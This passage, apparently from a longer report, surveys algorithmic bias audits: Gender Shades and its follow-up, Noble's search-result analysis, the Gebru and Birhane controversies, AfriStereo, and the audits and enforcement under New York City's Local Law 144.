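Other researchers and journalists also helped found the field. In 2014 Christian Sandvig, Karrie Karahalios and two colleagues proposed adapting tests for housing discrimination to online platforms, and described the scraping, sock puppet and crowd-sourced designs that auditors still use. Journalists at ProPublica audited COMPAS in 2016. The case that scholars of colour founded a practice is strongest for audits of face analysis and image datasets, where *Gender Shades* and the Tiny Images audit were the first to become widely known.

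The older civil rights audits also depended on the communities that faced discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues describe them as participatory action research, in which the people under study help design and carry out the work. Some community groups met the organisations they had tested to discuss the results. Such partnerships later became less common, partly because they took a lot of time and money and because universities gave researchers little reward for them.

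### Questions that came from experience

Sweeney's audit began when she searched for her own name and saw an ad that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" She paid the advertiser's fee and found that the company had no arrest record for her. A journalist who was with her suggested that the ad had appeared because her name sounded Black. Sweeney doubted this and set out to test it.

As a master's student at MIT, Buolamwini built the Aspire Mirror, an art project that detected a viewer's face in a mirror and replaced it with an animal or an inspiring person. In the Ford Foundation's *Fighting the “coded gaze”*, she recalls that the software struggled to detect her face but easily detected a white mask. In *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, Buolamwini (2024) explains that this experience with her "dark-skinned face" led her to found the Algorithmic Justice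 League, a campaign and research group.

As an intern at Clarifai, the company that later had the largest accuracy gap in *Saving Face*, Raji worked on a model to flag images unsuitable for viewing at work. She noticed that it flagged photographs of people of colour more often than photographs of white people. Its training data used pornography as examples of unsafe images and stock photographs as examples of safe ones, and the people in the pornography were more diverse.

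Not every auditor started from a personal incident. Birhane became more interested in how AI systems affect people about halfway through her doctorate in cognitive science, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Assessing AI’s Service to Humanity*.

### Evocative and algorithmic audits

In *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, Buolamwini (2022) distinguishes two ways of exposing a faulty system. An algorithmic audit measures performance across many cases, as *Gender Shades* did. An evocative audit shows what a failure means for a person, mainly through a "counter-demo" in which the audience watches the system fail.

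Buolamwini's best-known counter-demo shows software detecting a lighter-skinned woman's face but failing to detect Buolamwini's until she puts on a white mask. Another, the video poem *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*, shows products mislabelling famous Black women. One product labelled Oprah Winfrey male with a score of 76.5 percent, and another described Michelle Obama as a young man.

Buolamwini argues that error rates alone do not show how a failure harms people and may not move anyone to act. In *Hope and Joy*, her doctoral supervisor, Zuckerman (2021), attributes much of the fame of *Gender Shades* to the mask demonstration. He also points out that an evocative audit has a sample of one, so it is hard to generalise from.

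A viewer cannot tell whether the failure on screen happens to one person in three or one in ten thousand, and a company can fix the example without fixing the system. The two audits also tested different tasks, as the mask demonstration tested whether software detected a face, while *Gender Shades* measured whether products correctly labelled faces as male or female. The statistics therefore support the general complaint that face software worked worse for darker-skinned women, but do not measure how often the failure in the demonstration occurs.

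According to the thesis, *Gender Shades* and the video poem together reached more than a million people. This reach is evidence of public attention, but it does not show which of the two persuaded anyone.

### Reading search results

Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* started with a search for "black girls". Noble has said she was looking for things that might interest her stepdaughter and nieces. In 2011 the first result was a pornographic website, even though the search contained no sexual words.

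Noble treated a page of search results as a text to interpret. Her method can be broken down into four steps:

1. Choose words that name a group of people, without adding anything sexual or insulting.
2. Save the first page of results with the date, because rankings change.
3. Note who appears, in what role, who published each page and who earns money from it.
4. Compare the results with those for other groups, and with older stereotypes about the same group.

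Noble's last step goes beyond counting results. She connected the pornographic links, which might otherwise look like an accident of ranking, to a long history of portraying Black women as sexually available. She also argued that people trust a search engine as they would a library, although advertising pays for it.

Noble argued that a company that designs a ranking and profits from it is responsible for the results, even if, as a defender of the search engine could say, the ranking only reflects what people publish and click on. This is a reasonable argument about responsibility, but it does not explain why the results ranked highly. A page of results cannot show whether the popularity of the links or some other part of the ranking put them at the top.

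A handful of searches also cannot show how often a search engine demeans a group. Results vary with date, place and user. The method is best for finding a problem and explaining why it is harmful. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe used a similar approach on LAION-400M ten years later.

### Whether experience makes a better auditor

Buolamwini's thesis draws on Black feminist thought, including the idea of the "outsider within". The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins used this term for people who work inside an institution without fully belonging to it, and who may notice what its members take for granted. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru similarly objects that scientists learn to adopt a "view from nowhere" when they should bring their own point of view to their work.

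Part of this argument is simple probability. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's product mislabelled 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men. Suppose ten engineers each try it once on their own face:

- chance of seeing a mistake = 1 − the chance that the product labels every face correctly

If all ten team members who try the product are lighter-skinned men, the chance that it fails for at least one of them is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so the team could honestly report that it worked for everyone who tried it. If two are darker-skinned women and the other eight are lighter-skinned men, the chance is 1 − (0.653² × 0.997⁸), or about 58 percent.

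Auditors can draw on their own experience to decide where to look. Someone who doesn't know the word "desi" will not search a dataset for it. People who have suffered a harm may also be more willing to spend months investigating it.

But many harms are invisible to the people they affect. A patient whom the health-care algorithm ranked too low could not see the scores of healthier white patients. A job applicant whom pymetrics rejected everywhere could not tell whether the games or the competition was to blame. Obermeyer, Bommasani and their colleagues found these patterns by comparing thousands of records. A sincere complaint can also be wrong, or at least unproven. After the complaints about the Apple Card, New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair-lending law by Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer.

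A finding has to hold regardless of who makes it, which is the usual reply to the argument from experience. Sweeney and Buolamwini worked to that standard. Each took her question from her own experience, but neither presented her own case as proof, and both went on to test large numbers of other people's names or faces.

Auditors still have to choose which groups to compare and which errors matter most, as in the dispute over COMPAS, because measurement does not settle these questions. A group with different backgrounds may at least notice that it is making these choices.

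### Later evidence from other teams

Other teams have broadly confirmed several of these findings. NIST's 2019 tests found gaps between groups in most face recognition algorithms, and MIT accepted that Tiny Images contained the offensive labels that Prabhu and Birhane had found. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's audit of job ads supports Sweeney's suspicion about ad delivery, but it studied gender and did not repeat her test.

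The evidence for some broader claims is weaker. When the Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced the audit of hateful captions in LAION's datasets, it quoted Birhane as concluding that scale "only degrades the datasets further" and reported that a model trained on the larger dataset was five times as likely to associate Black men with "criminal". The fuller study a year later found such an increase in only one of the three model designs it could compare, which is too little to establish a general law about scale.

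### Who audits and who bears the cost

There is little systematic evidence about who carries out audits or whose audits other researchers cite. A good study would need to ask researchers how they identify, because guessing from names or photographs would repeat the mistakes that auditors criticise in software.

Most of the evidence about the burdens of this work comes from personal accounts. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she was the first Black woman to be a research scientist at Google, and that only two more joined among hundreds of research scientists while she was there. She described writing document after document about diversity on top of her research, and meetings in which nobody listened. Other people who study technology companies have faced lawsuits and visa bans, so these accounts don't establish how much heavier the burden is for scholars of colour doing the same work.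 They do show that people from small minorities spend time explaining their situation to colleagues, which a count of lawsuits would miss.

### Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. With several Google colleagues and outside researchers, including the linguist Emily Bender, she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. The title refers to programs that string words together by probability without regard to their meaning. The paper was a critical review of existing research, not an audit. It warned that web text over-represents some people's views, that datasets had become too large to document, and that training used a lot of energy.

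Google asked for the paper to be withdrawn, and Gebru left the company in early December. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her message to colleagues and the email that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, sent to staff. The two accounts differ on most of the important points.

| | Gebru's account | Dean's account |
|---|---|---|
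| Notice | She told the publicity and policy staff before writing the paper, and sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment | Reviewers received it a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and it went to the conference before they had responded |
| Criticism | A manager could only read her a confidential document, and would not identify who had written it | The paper ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias, and Google told the authors why it fell short |
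| Departure | Google fired her after she criticised its diversity efforts in a message to colleagues | She set conditions for staying, including the names of everyone consulted, and Google accepted her resignation |

Fortune (2020) also reports that managers told Gebru her message was inconsistent with a manager's duties.

Both accounts of the notice may be accurate, since telling the publicity staff about a planned paper is different from submitting it for formal review. Dean says Gebru wrote that if Google refused her conditions, she would leave and agree on an end date. Even in Dean's version, then, Google decided that she would leave at once, whether her departure is called a resignation or a firing. Gebru recalls that she learned of it from members of her team, after the company had cut off her account.

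Outsiders cannot judge Google's internal review because it is confidential. But the conference's own reviewers accepted the paper, and Gebru and her co-authors published it in March 2021. It warned that blocklists like the one used for C4 could suppress writing by lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4 supported this warning later that year.

By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review. Gebru argued that ethics researchers at technology companies need legal protection as employees and whistleblowers, that governments should supervise the companies, and that more research should be independent of them. She warned that without these changes, company ethics teams risk becoming a "fig leaf".

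Her memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, is due in February 2027, according to Porchlight Books' *Deep Unlearning*.

### Birhane's keynote at the UN summit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, organises an annual summit called AI for Good. Birhane was to give a keynote at the July 2025 summit in Geneva on AI as a supposed solution to social problems. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]* writes that she had submitted an abstract more than a month before the keynote and her slides a week before. Two hours before she was due to speak, the organisers told her to change the talk substantially or hold an informal conversation on stage without slides.

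By her account, they went through the slides together. She removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and replaced "genocide" with "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she had also removed a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data. She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that the slide would not single out these companies. They then told her to withdraw but changed their minds about ten minutes later, and she gave the speech with that slide.

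The ITU responded that all speakers "are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society. Coda Story noted that the ITU did not deny demanding cuts.

Birhane published both versions of her slides, so readers can check what changed. The slides do not show who asked for each change or why, and the ITU has not given its own detailed account. Birhane believes the organisers wanted to protect the industry. They may also have wanted to avoid a political dispute over the war in Gaza, which would better explain the changes that did not involve any company.

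She supported her view with a count of the summit's 82 main-stage speakers, of whom 37 came from companies, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. The count suggests whose views the programme favoured, but it does not explain the decision about her speech. The disputed slides were not about her dataset audits, so the case is evidence of how freely a prominent auditor can criticise companies in public, rather than of the suppression of an audit. According to *Computer Says MozFest*, she was later invited to give the uncensored talk at MozFest, a festival run by Mozilla.

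### The Algorithmic Justice League

These scholars have also built organisations. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League combines research with art and campaigning. In July 2025 it published *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), a study of face scans at US airport checkpoints. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares travellers' faces with their identity documents, and travellers may refuse. The league asked travellers to record their experiences on a scorecard, and 420 people at 91 airports did so. It had collected an earlier set of scorecards before Buolamwini testified to the US Commission on Civil Rights in 2024.

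| Share of travellers who reported | Early results, March 2024 | Final study, March 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of face recognition | over 90% | 74% |
| No sign about opting out | over 85% | 56% |
| No spoken notice or request for consent | over 95% | 99% |

Sixty-seven percent of people who refused the TSA's facial recognition scan reported verbal abuse, public shaming or what they perceived as extra scrutiny, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025).

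The travellers chose to take part in a campaign against the scans, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages do not describe passengers in general. The fall in the first two rows could mean that the TSA improved its signs or that different people answered. The last row is harder to dismiss, because almost nobody at any of the airports reported hearing about a right that the TSA's own policy gives them.

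This audit did not measure the software's accuracy, and the league has asked the TSA to publish error rates by race, gender, age and skin colour. In her testimony, Buolamwini argued that even perfect face recognition would be dangerous, because it would make surveillance more effective. She gave the example of Melanie Otis, a tenant with impaired sight who lent her key fob to a friend bringing groceries. Otis was nearly evicted after cameras bought with public housing money showed that she had lent it.

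The league also took the documentary *Coded Bias* to six continents in a tour that ended in February 2026.

### DAIR and the Data Workers' Inquiry

A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She had earlier co-founded Black in AI, which supports Black researchers in the field. DAIR does much of its work with people whose labour AI companies depend on or whose jobs those companies have changed. One of its researchers, Adrienne Williams, is a former Amazon delivery driver. DAIR's posts from late 2025 describe a report that builds on her experience and on many in-depth interviews.

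DAIR also takes part in the Data Workers' Inquiry, which revives the participatory approach of the early civil rights surveys. Data workers review disturbing content and label the examples that AI systems learn from. In the inquiry, they help choose the questions, interpret the answers and decide how to present them. One of the project's reports examines a convention on platform work that the International Labour Organization scheduled for a vote in June 2026.

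Workers can describe conditions that an outside researcher might never hear about, but they may risk their jobs by doing so, and those willing to take part may not be typical of the workforce. The inquiry is therefore better for describing how the work is done than for estimating how common a particular abuse is.

### The AI Accountability Lab

Birhane launched the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin in November 2024. Foundations pay for much of its work. The MacArthur Foundation has given it $400,000 since 2024, and the European AI & Society Fund awarded it €199,978 in June 2025 to develop an audit framework, according to Vasylchenko (2026) in *Holding AI Accountable*. The framework is meant to combine computational measurements with theories of justice and existing law.

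In March 2026 the lab reported that only four providers had published the training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires, all for small or open-source models (ADAPT, *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*, 2026). The researchers also devised a grading method that providers and regulators can use to check whether a summary is complete. Enforcement had not yet begun, which may explain some of the delay.

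In May 2026 the AI Accountability Lab and its partners published a study of how AI companies influence regulation. They identified 27 patterns from research literature and media reports, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026). This method can document what companies do, but not how often they do it, because journalists report only some cases. The lab also published work that year on AI companion apps and on the terms of use of generative AI services.

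### AfriStereo and stereotypes in three African countries

Auditors and the people they study are concentrated in rich countries. In *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Septiandri and colleagues examined 128 papers from a leading conference on fairness in computing. All the papers had human participants, and in 84 percent of them every participant came from a Western country. An audit that covers only American racial groups will miss stereotypes about the Igbo, Kikuyu or Serer.

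In *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) set out to fill part of this gap. Most of the team work at YUX Design, a company in Dakar. They asked 107 volunteers from Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, in English or French, to write down stereotypes common in their societies. The answers contained 1,163 distinct stereotypes about gender, age, profession, ethnicity and religion.

Software split each answer into a group and a trait, such as "Yoruba people" and "loud", and team members checked the results. They kept combinations such as "young Nigerian men" together, because a stereotype about young Nigerian men may not apply to young people, Nigerians or men in general. They then paired each stereotype with a contrary statement, and used a language model to help expand the collection to more than 5,000 pairs. To test a model, they measured how often it preferred the stereotype:

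- bias preference ratio = pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype ÷ all pairs tested

A ratio of 0.5 means no overall preference. Nine of the eleven models, released between 2019 and 2024, showed a statistically significant preference for stereotypes, with ratios from 0.63 to 0.78. The bias was clearest for age, profession and gender. Models built for specialised subjects appeared less biased.

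A high ratio does not always mean prejudice against the named group, because a model may assign a higher probability to "loud" than to its opposite whichever group the sentence mentions. Repeating each pair with other groups would help separate the two explanations, much as Stepanova and colleagues did in their example about boys, girls and mathematics.

AfriStereo recruited its survey volunteers through social media and personal contacts, so most lived in well-connected cities. About two-thirds came from Nigeria and only about 12 people from Senegal. The French answers were translated into English but not systematically translated back to check for changes in meaning. AfriStereo is therefore good evidence that these stereotypes exist and that models reproduce many of them, but weak evidence of how widely people in each country hold them.

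### Audits from South Asia and Latin America

Le Beux and colleagues built on similar projects elsewhere. SPICE collected stereotypes in India through community surveys and covers caste and home state, which American tests omit. A Ugandan benchmark from Crane AI Labs tests cultural knowledge as well as stereotypes. SeeGULL covers 178 countries, but a language model generated its stereotypes and people then rated them. This is much faster but can miss stereotypes the model never learned.

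Local knowledge also helps auditors avoid false findings, such as the apparent bias against rural Indian students that disappeared once Mishra and Gorana corrected the transcripts.

Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires challenged a system in use in Argentina. In 2018 the government of Salta province announced that it was working with Microsoft to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers, using data on families in poor districts. The governor claimed the system could identify these girls years in advance. The researchers examined the published method and found that the test data included many near-copies of training records, which made the reported accuracy too high. They also warned that families might not answer questions about teenage pregnancy truthfully, which would make the data unreliable.

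In HESEIA (2025), a more recent Latin American project, high-school teachers and their students drew on stereotypes they knew from their own lives to write tens of thousands of sentences for testing language models. The researchers found that current models failed to recognise more of the stereotypes in this collection than in earlier datasets.

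## What audits have changed

Even an accurate audit achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. When something does change, it is hard to tell whether the audit was the reason, because companies update products and withdraw datasets for many reasons and seldom say which one mattered. To credit an audit with a change, a researcher needs measurements from before and after the audit and some idea of what would have happened without it.

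### The follow-up to Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results, with no companies named, to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017 and published the names in February 2018. Security researchers report software flaws similarly, to give a company time to fix a problem before the public hears about it. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the three companies' products again in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and the smaller face recognition company Kairos, neither of which was in the first audit.

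The table shows how often each product got the gender of a darker-skinned woman wrong.

| Company | In the first audit | Error, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

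There are good reasons to think the audit contributed. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their new versions, and the biggest improvement was for the group it had highlighted. (Lighter-skinned men gained almost nothing, but the products already made very few mistakes on them.)

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017. If Amazon's product had mislabelled half of the darker-skinned women then, its error rate for them would have fallen by about 19 points without the company being named, which is more than IBM's did. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to *Gender Shades*, which means the audit had affected Kairos too. With only five companies, differences in their size or skill could explain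 much of the result.

After the follow-up had named Amazon too, *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's gender classifier worked almost equally well for all four groups. This fits the idea that naming a company pushes it to improve. However, *Saving Face* tested the classifier on photographs of celebrities, so the two results are not directly comparable.

The follow-up also showed why outsiders should do the retesting. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent.

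The audit's influence on policy is harder to trace. Politicians and civil rights groups cited it in letters about police use of face recognition, and several American cities restricted the technology. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused sales to the police for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to them until Congress regulated the technology. All three announcements came during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, and the protests were probably the more immediate cause.

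### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

The most visible result of a dataset audit is the dataset's withdrawal, as with Tiny Images and LAION-5B. Birhane and colleagues also credit a *Financial Times* investigation with ending Microsoft's distribution of MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of celebrities and other people with pictures online, but Microsoft told the newspaper that it stopped because the employee who ran the site had left.

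Taking down a download page does not remove the copies people already have. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analyzed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets of faces or people. Their owners had withdrawn two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and a set of surveillance footage from Duke University, in 2019, but researchers kept using them through copies and through new datasets that other people had made from them.

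A derived dataset does not always keep the original's problem. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the most widely used test sets in computer vision, are subsets of Tiny Images that people relabelled by hand. They do not use the slurs as labels, so the audit of Tiny Images gives little reason to abandon them. A cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M does keep the original problem, because the people in it still have not consented.

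Withdrawing a dataset also does not change models that developers have already trained on it. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, had used parts of LAION-5B long before Thiel searched the dataset.

LAION's cleaned re-release removed links to suspected abuse material, the most urgent problem, but Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that it still over-represented white people and men. A dataset described as cleaned may therefore have had only some of its problems fixed.

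### What followed from 341 academic audits

Few academic audits have had such clear results. Birhane and colleagues looked for documented consequences of the 341 academic audits they collected, including changes to products, new policies and press coverage, and found that the effects were often unclear. Many academics did not ask for any consequences. Only 14 percent of abstracts for algorithm audits and 9 percent for dataset audits contained the word "accountability".

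Journalists, campaign groups and regulators often achieved more. Reporting by The Markup and ProPublica contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing ads. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped end the Home Office's use of an algorithm that sorted visa applications. In Idaho, the ACLU won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had calculated for people with developmental disabilities.

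Birhane and colleagues noticed that in successful audits, the auditors usually named a specific company or product and said what it should change. The auditors also publicised the results, and many worked with or for the people the system had harmed. Some, such as regulators, could legally demand evidence. It seemed to matter less whether the auditors were internal or external, or whether they did the work before or after the system's release.

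The hiring company HireVue commissioned its own audit and set the scope, and critics found the result too general to support any particular demand. HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The reviewers included every suitable academic paper they found at a set of conferences, most of which were unlikely to be famous. For the other fields, they picked a few organisations, such as "two of the most prominent outlets" in journalism. Organisations become prominent partly because their work has effects, so academia would probably have looked less effective even if a typical academic audit achieved as much as a typical newspaper investigation.

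The academic sample also left out journals such as *Science*, which published the audit that led the manufacturer of the health-care algorithm to work on a fix. Some of the consequences outside academia had little to do with bias. One of the regulatory successes was a £12.7 million British fine against TikTok for misusing children's data.

The review also cannot show that the shared features caused the successes. Auditors may be more willing to name a company and make demands when they have strong evidence, and the evidence itself could be what persuades people to act.

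### New York City's required audits

A government can require audits so that accountability does not depend on companies volunteering for them. New York City was the first to require them for commercial hiring software, under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers who use a covered tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines for violations are $500 to $1,500 a day.

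The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects people, auditors work out impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, they replace the selection rate with a scoring rate:

- scoring rate = people in a group who score above the median of all applicants ÷ people in the group

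The scoring rate can fail to reflect a gap among the highest scorers, who are often the only people an employer considers. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those belong to group A, the impact ratio for interviews is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25.

Very small groups cause the reverse problem. In the department's hypothetical example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids misleading results, but it mostly leaves out Indigenous applicants.

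New York City's law on automated employment decision tools does not stop an employer from using a tool after a bad audit result. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no specific action in response to an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

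### Employers who published nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Since outsiders cannot see how an employer weighs a score, they cannot tell whether its silence is lawful. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

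Some employers do seem to stay silent deliberately. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost more than the city's fines. Withholding such audits would also help explain why only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, when auditors said many tools on the market fall below that level.

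### Pooled, invented and missing data

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit conducted under the law that they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, published in 44 reports by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies.

In this larger collection, 53 percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, which counted individual ratios. An audit may report 20 or more ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53 percent.

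Readers struggle to learn anything about a particular employer from these audits, partly because the law allows pooled data. An employer can rely on an audit that combines records from many users of the same tool if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Those users do not need to be hiring for the same type of job. Pooling hid most of the adverse impact in the pymetrics records, and readers of these audits often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit.

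If there are too few real records, auditors may use test data, and the city sets no standard for it. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores do not measure how the tool treats real people.

Missing data is more common. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

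- lowest possible selection rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)
- highest possible selection rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most selected group also has a selection rate of 50 percent. The reported impact ratio is 1.00. If the race of another 50 applicants is unknown, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33. By this method, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

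Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent. Even so, an employer with a lot of missing data cannot use a ratio just above 0.8 as evidence that its tool is fair.

### The review of the city's enforcement

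In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

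The department relied mainly on complaints from the public. Its commissioner had told the city council in June 2025 that it had not received many (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 percent never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they do not know that software assessed them.

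The commissioner's testimony suggests another cause. She said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the task. The Comptroller found that the department had not consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. That could make Local Law 144 more effective, but inspectors will still have to find out which employers use a covered tool.

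### Legal duties elsewhere

Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use it, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. Illinois does not require employers to measure bias, as New York City does, but New York City attaches no consequence to the result. A worker in Illinois may therefore have a stronger legal claim but less evidence to support it.

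The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Developers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. They can generally certify the software without an outside auditor, and do not have to publish impact ratios. These duties were originally set to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

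US federal policy has moved away from measuring outcomes. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department issued an opinion against the federal hiring guidelines in June 2026. An executive order cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, so workers can still sue. Local Law 144 also remains in force.

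The change may make New York employers more willing to publish a low ratio in their audits, if they no longer expect a federal investigation. But it also greatly weakens the threat of federal enforcement, which the law's supporters had partly counted on to make employers choose fairer tools.

### Audits for show

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a company look responsible without changing how it behaves. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives false assurance and can excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce.

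Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, under pressure from Congress and campaign groups. The audit covered the company's policies more than its algorithms. In their final report in 2020, the auditors, led by a former ACLU official, called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But Facebook had not committed to following the recommendations, and its chief operating officer said that it would not make every change. Even an independent and critical audit can serve as a show of accountability if the company decides what happens next.

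Gerchick and colleagues found a hiring software vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another problem was that one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

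Defenders of audits reply that these are faults of particular audits, and that better rules can fix them. The German Marshall Fund itself wants to make audits more reliable, and recommends that rules state who may conduct an audit, what it covers, what it is for and which standards apply. Laura Murphy, who led the Facebook audit, has argued that it produced important practical results, which later scandals overshadowed.

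Even a weak legal requirement to publish audits can produce useful evidence. Without Local Law 144, Gerchick and colleagues could not have shown that half of the audits contained a ratio below 0.8, or that some of the data was random. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive in a standard format and keep old versions available, so that outsiders can check them.

But New York's experience also shows that a clear standard is not enough. The city had an exact formula and a definition of independence, yet employers could still choose whether their tool was covered, whose data to use and, in practice, whether to publish the results. A stricter formula would not have changed those choices, but it probably would have helped to have an inspector who could see which tools employers use, and to require employers to fix or stop using a tool that fails.
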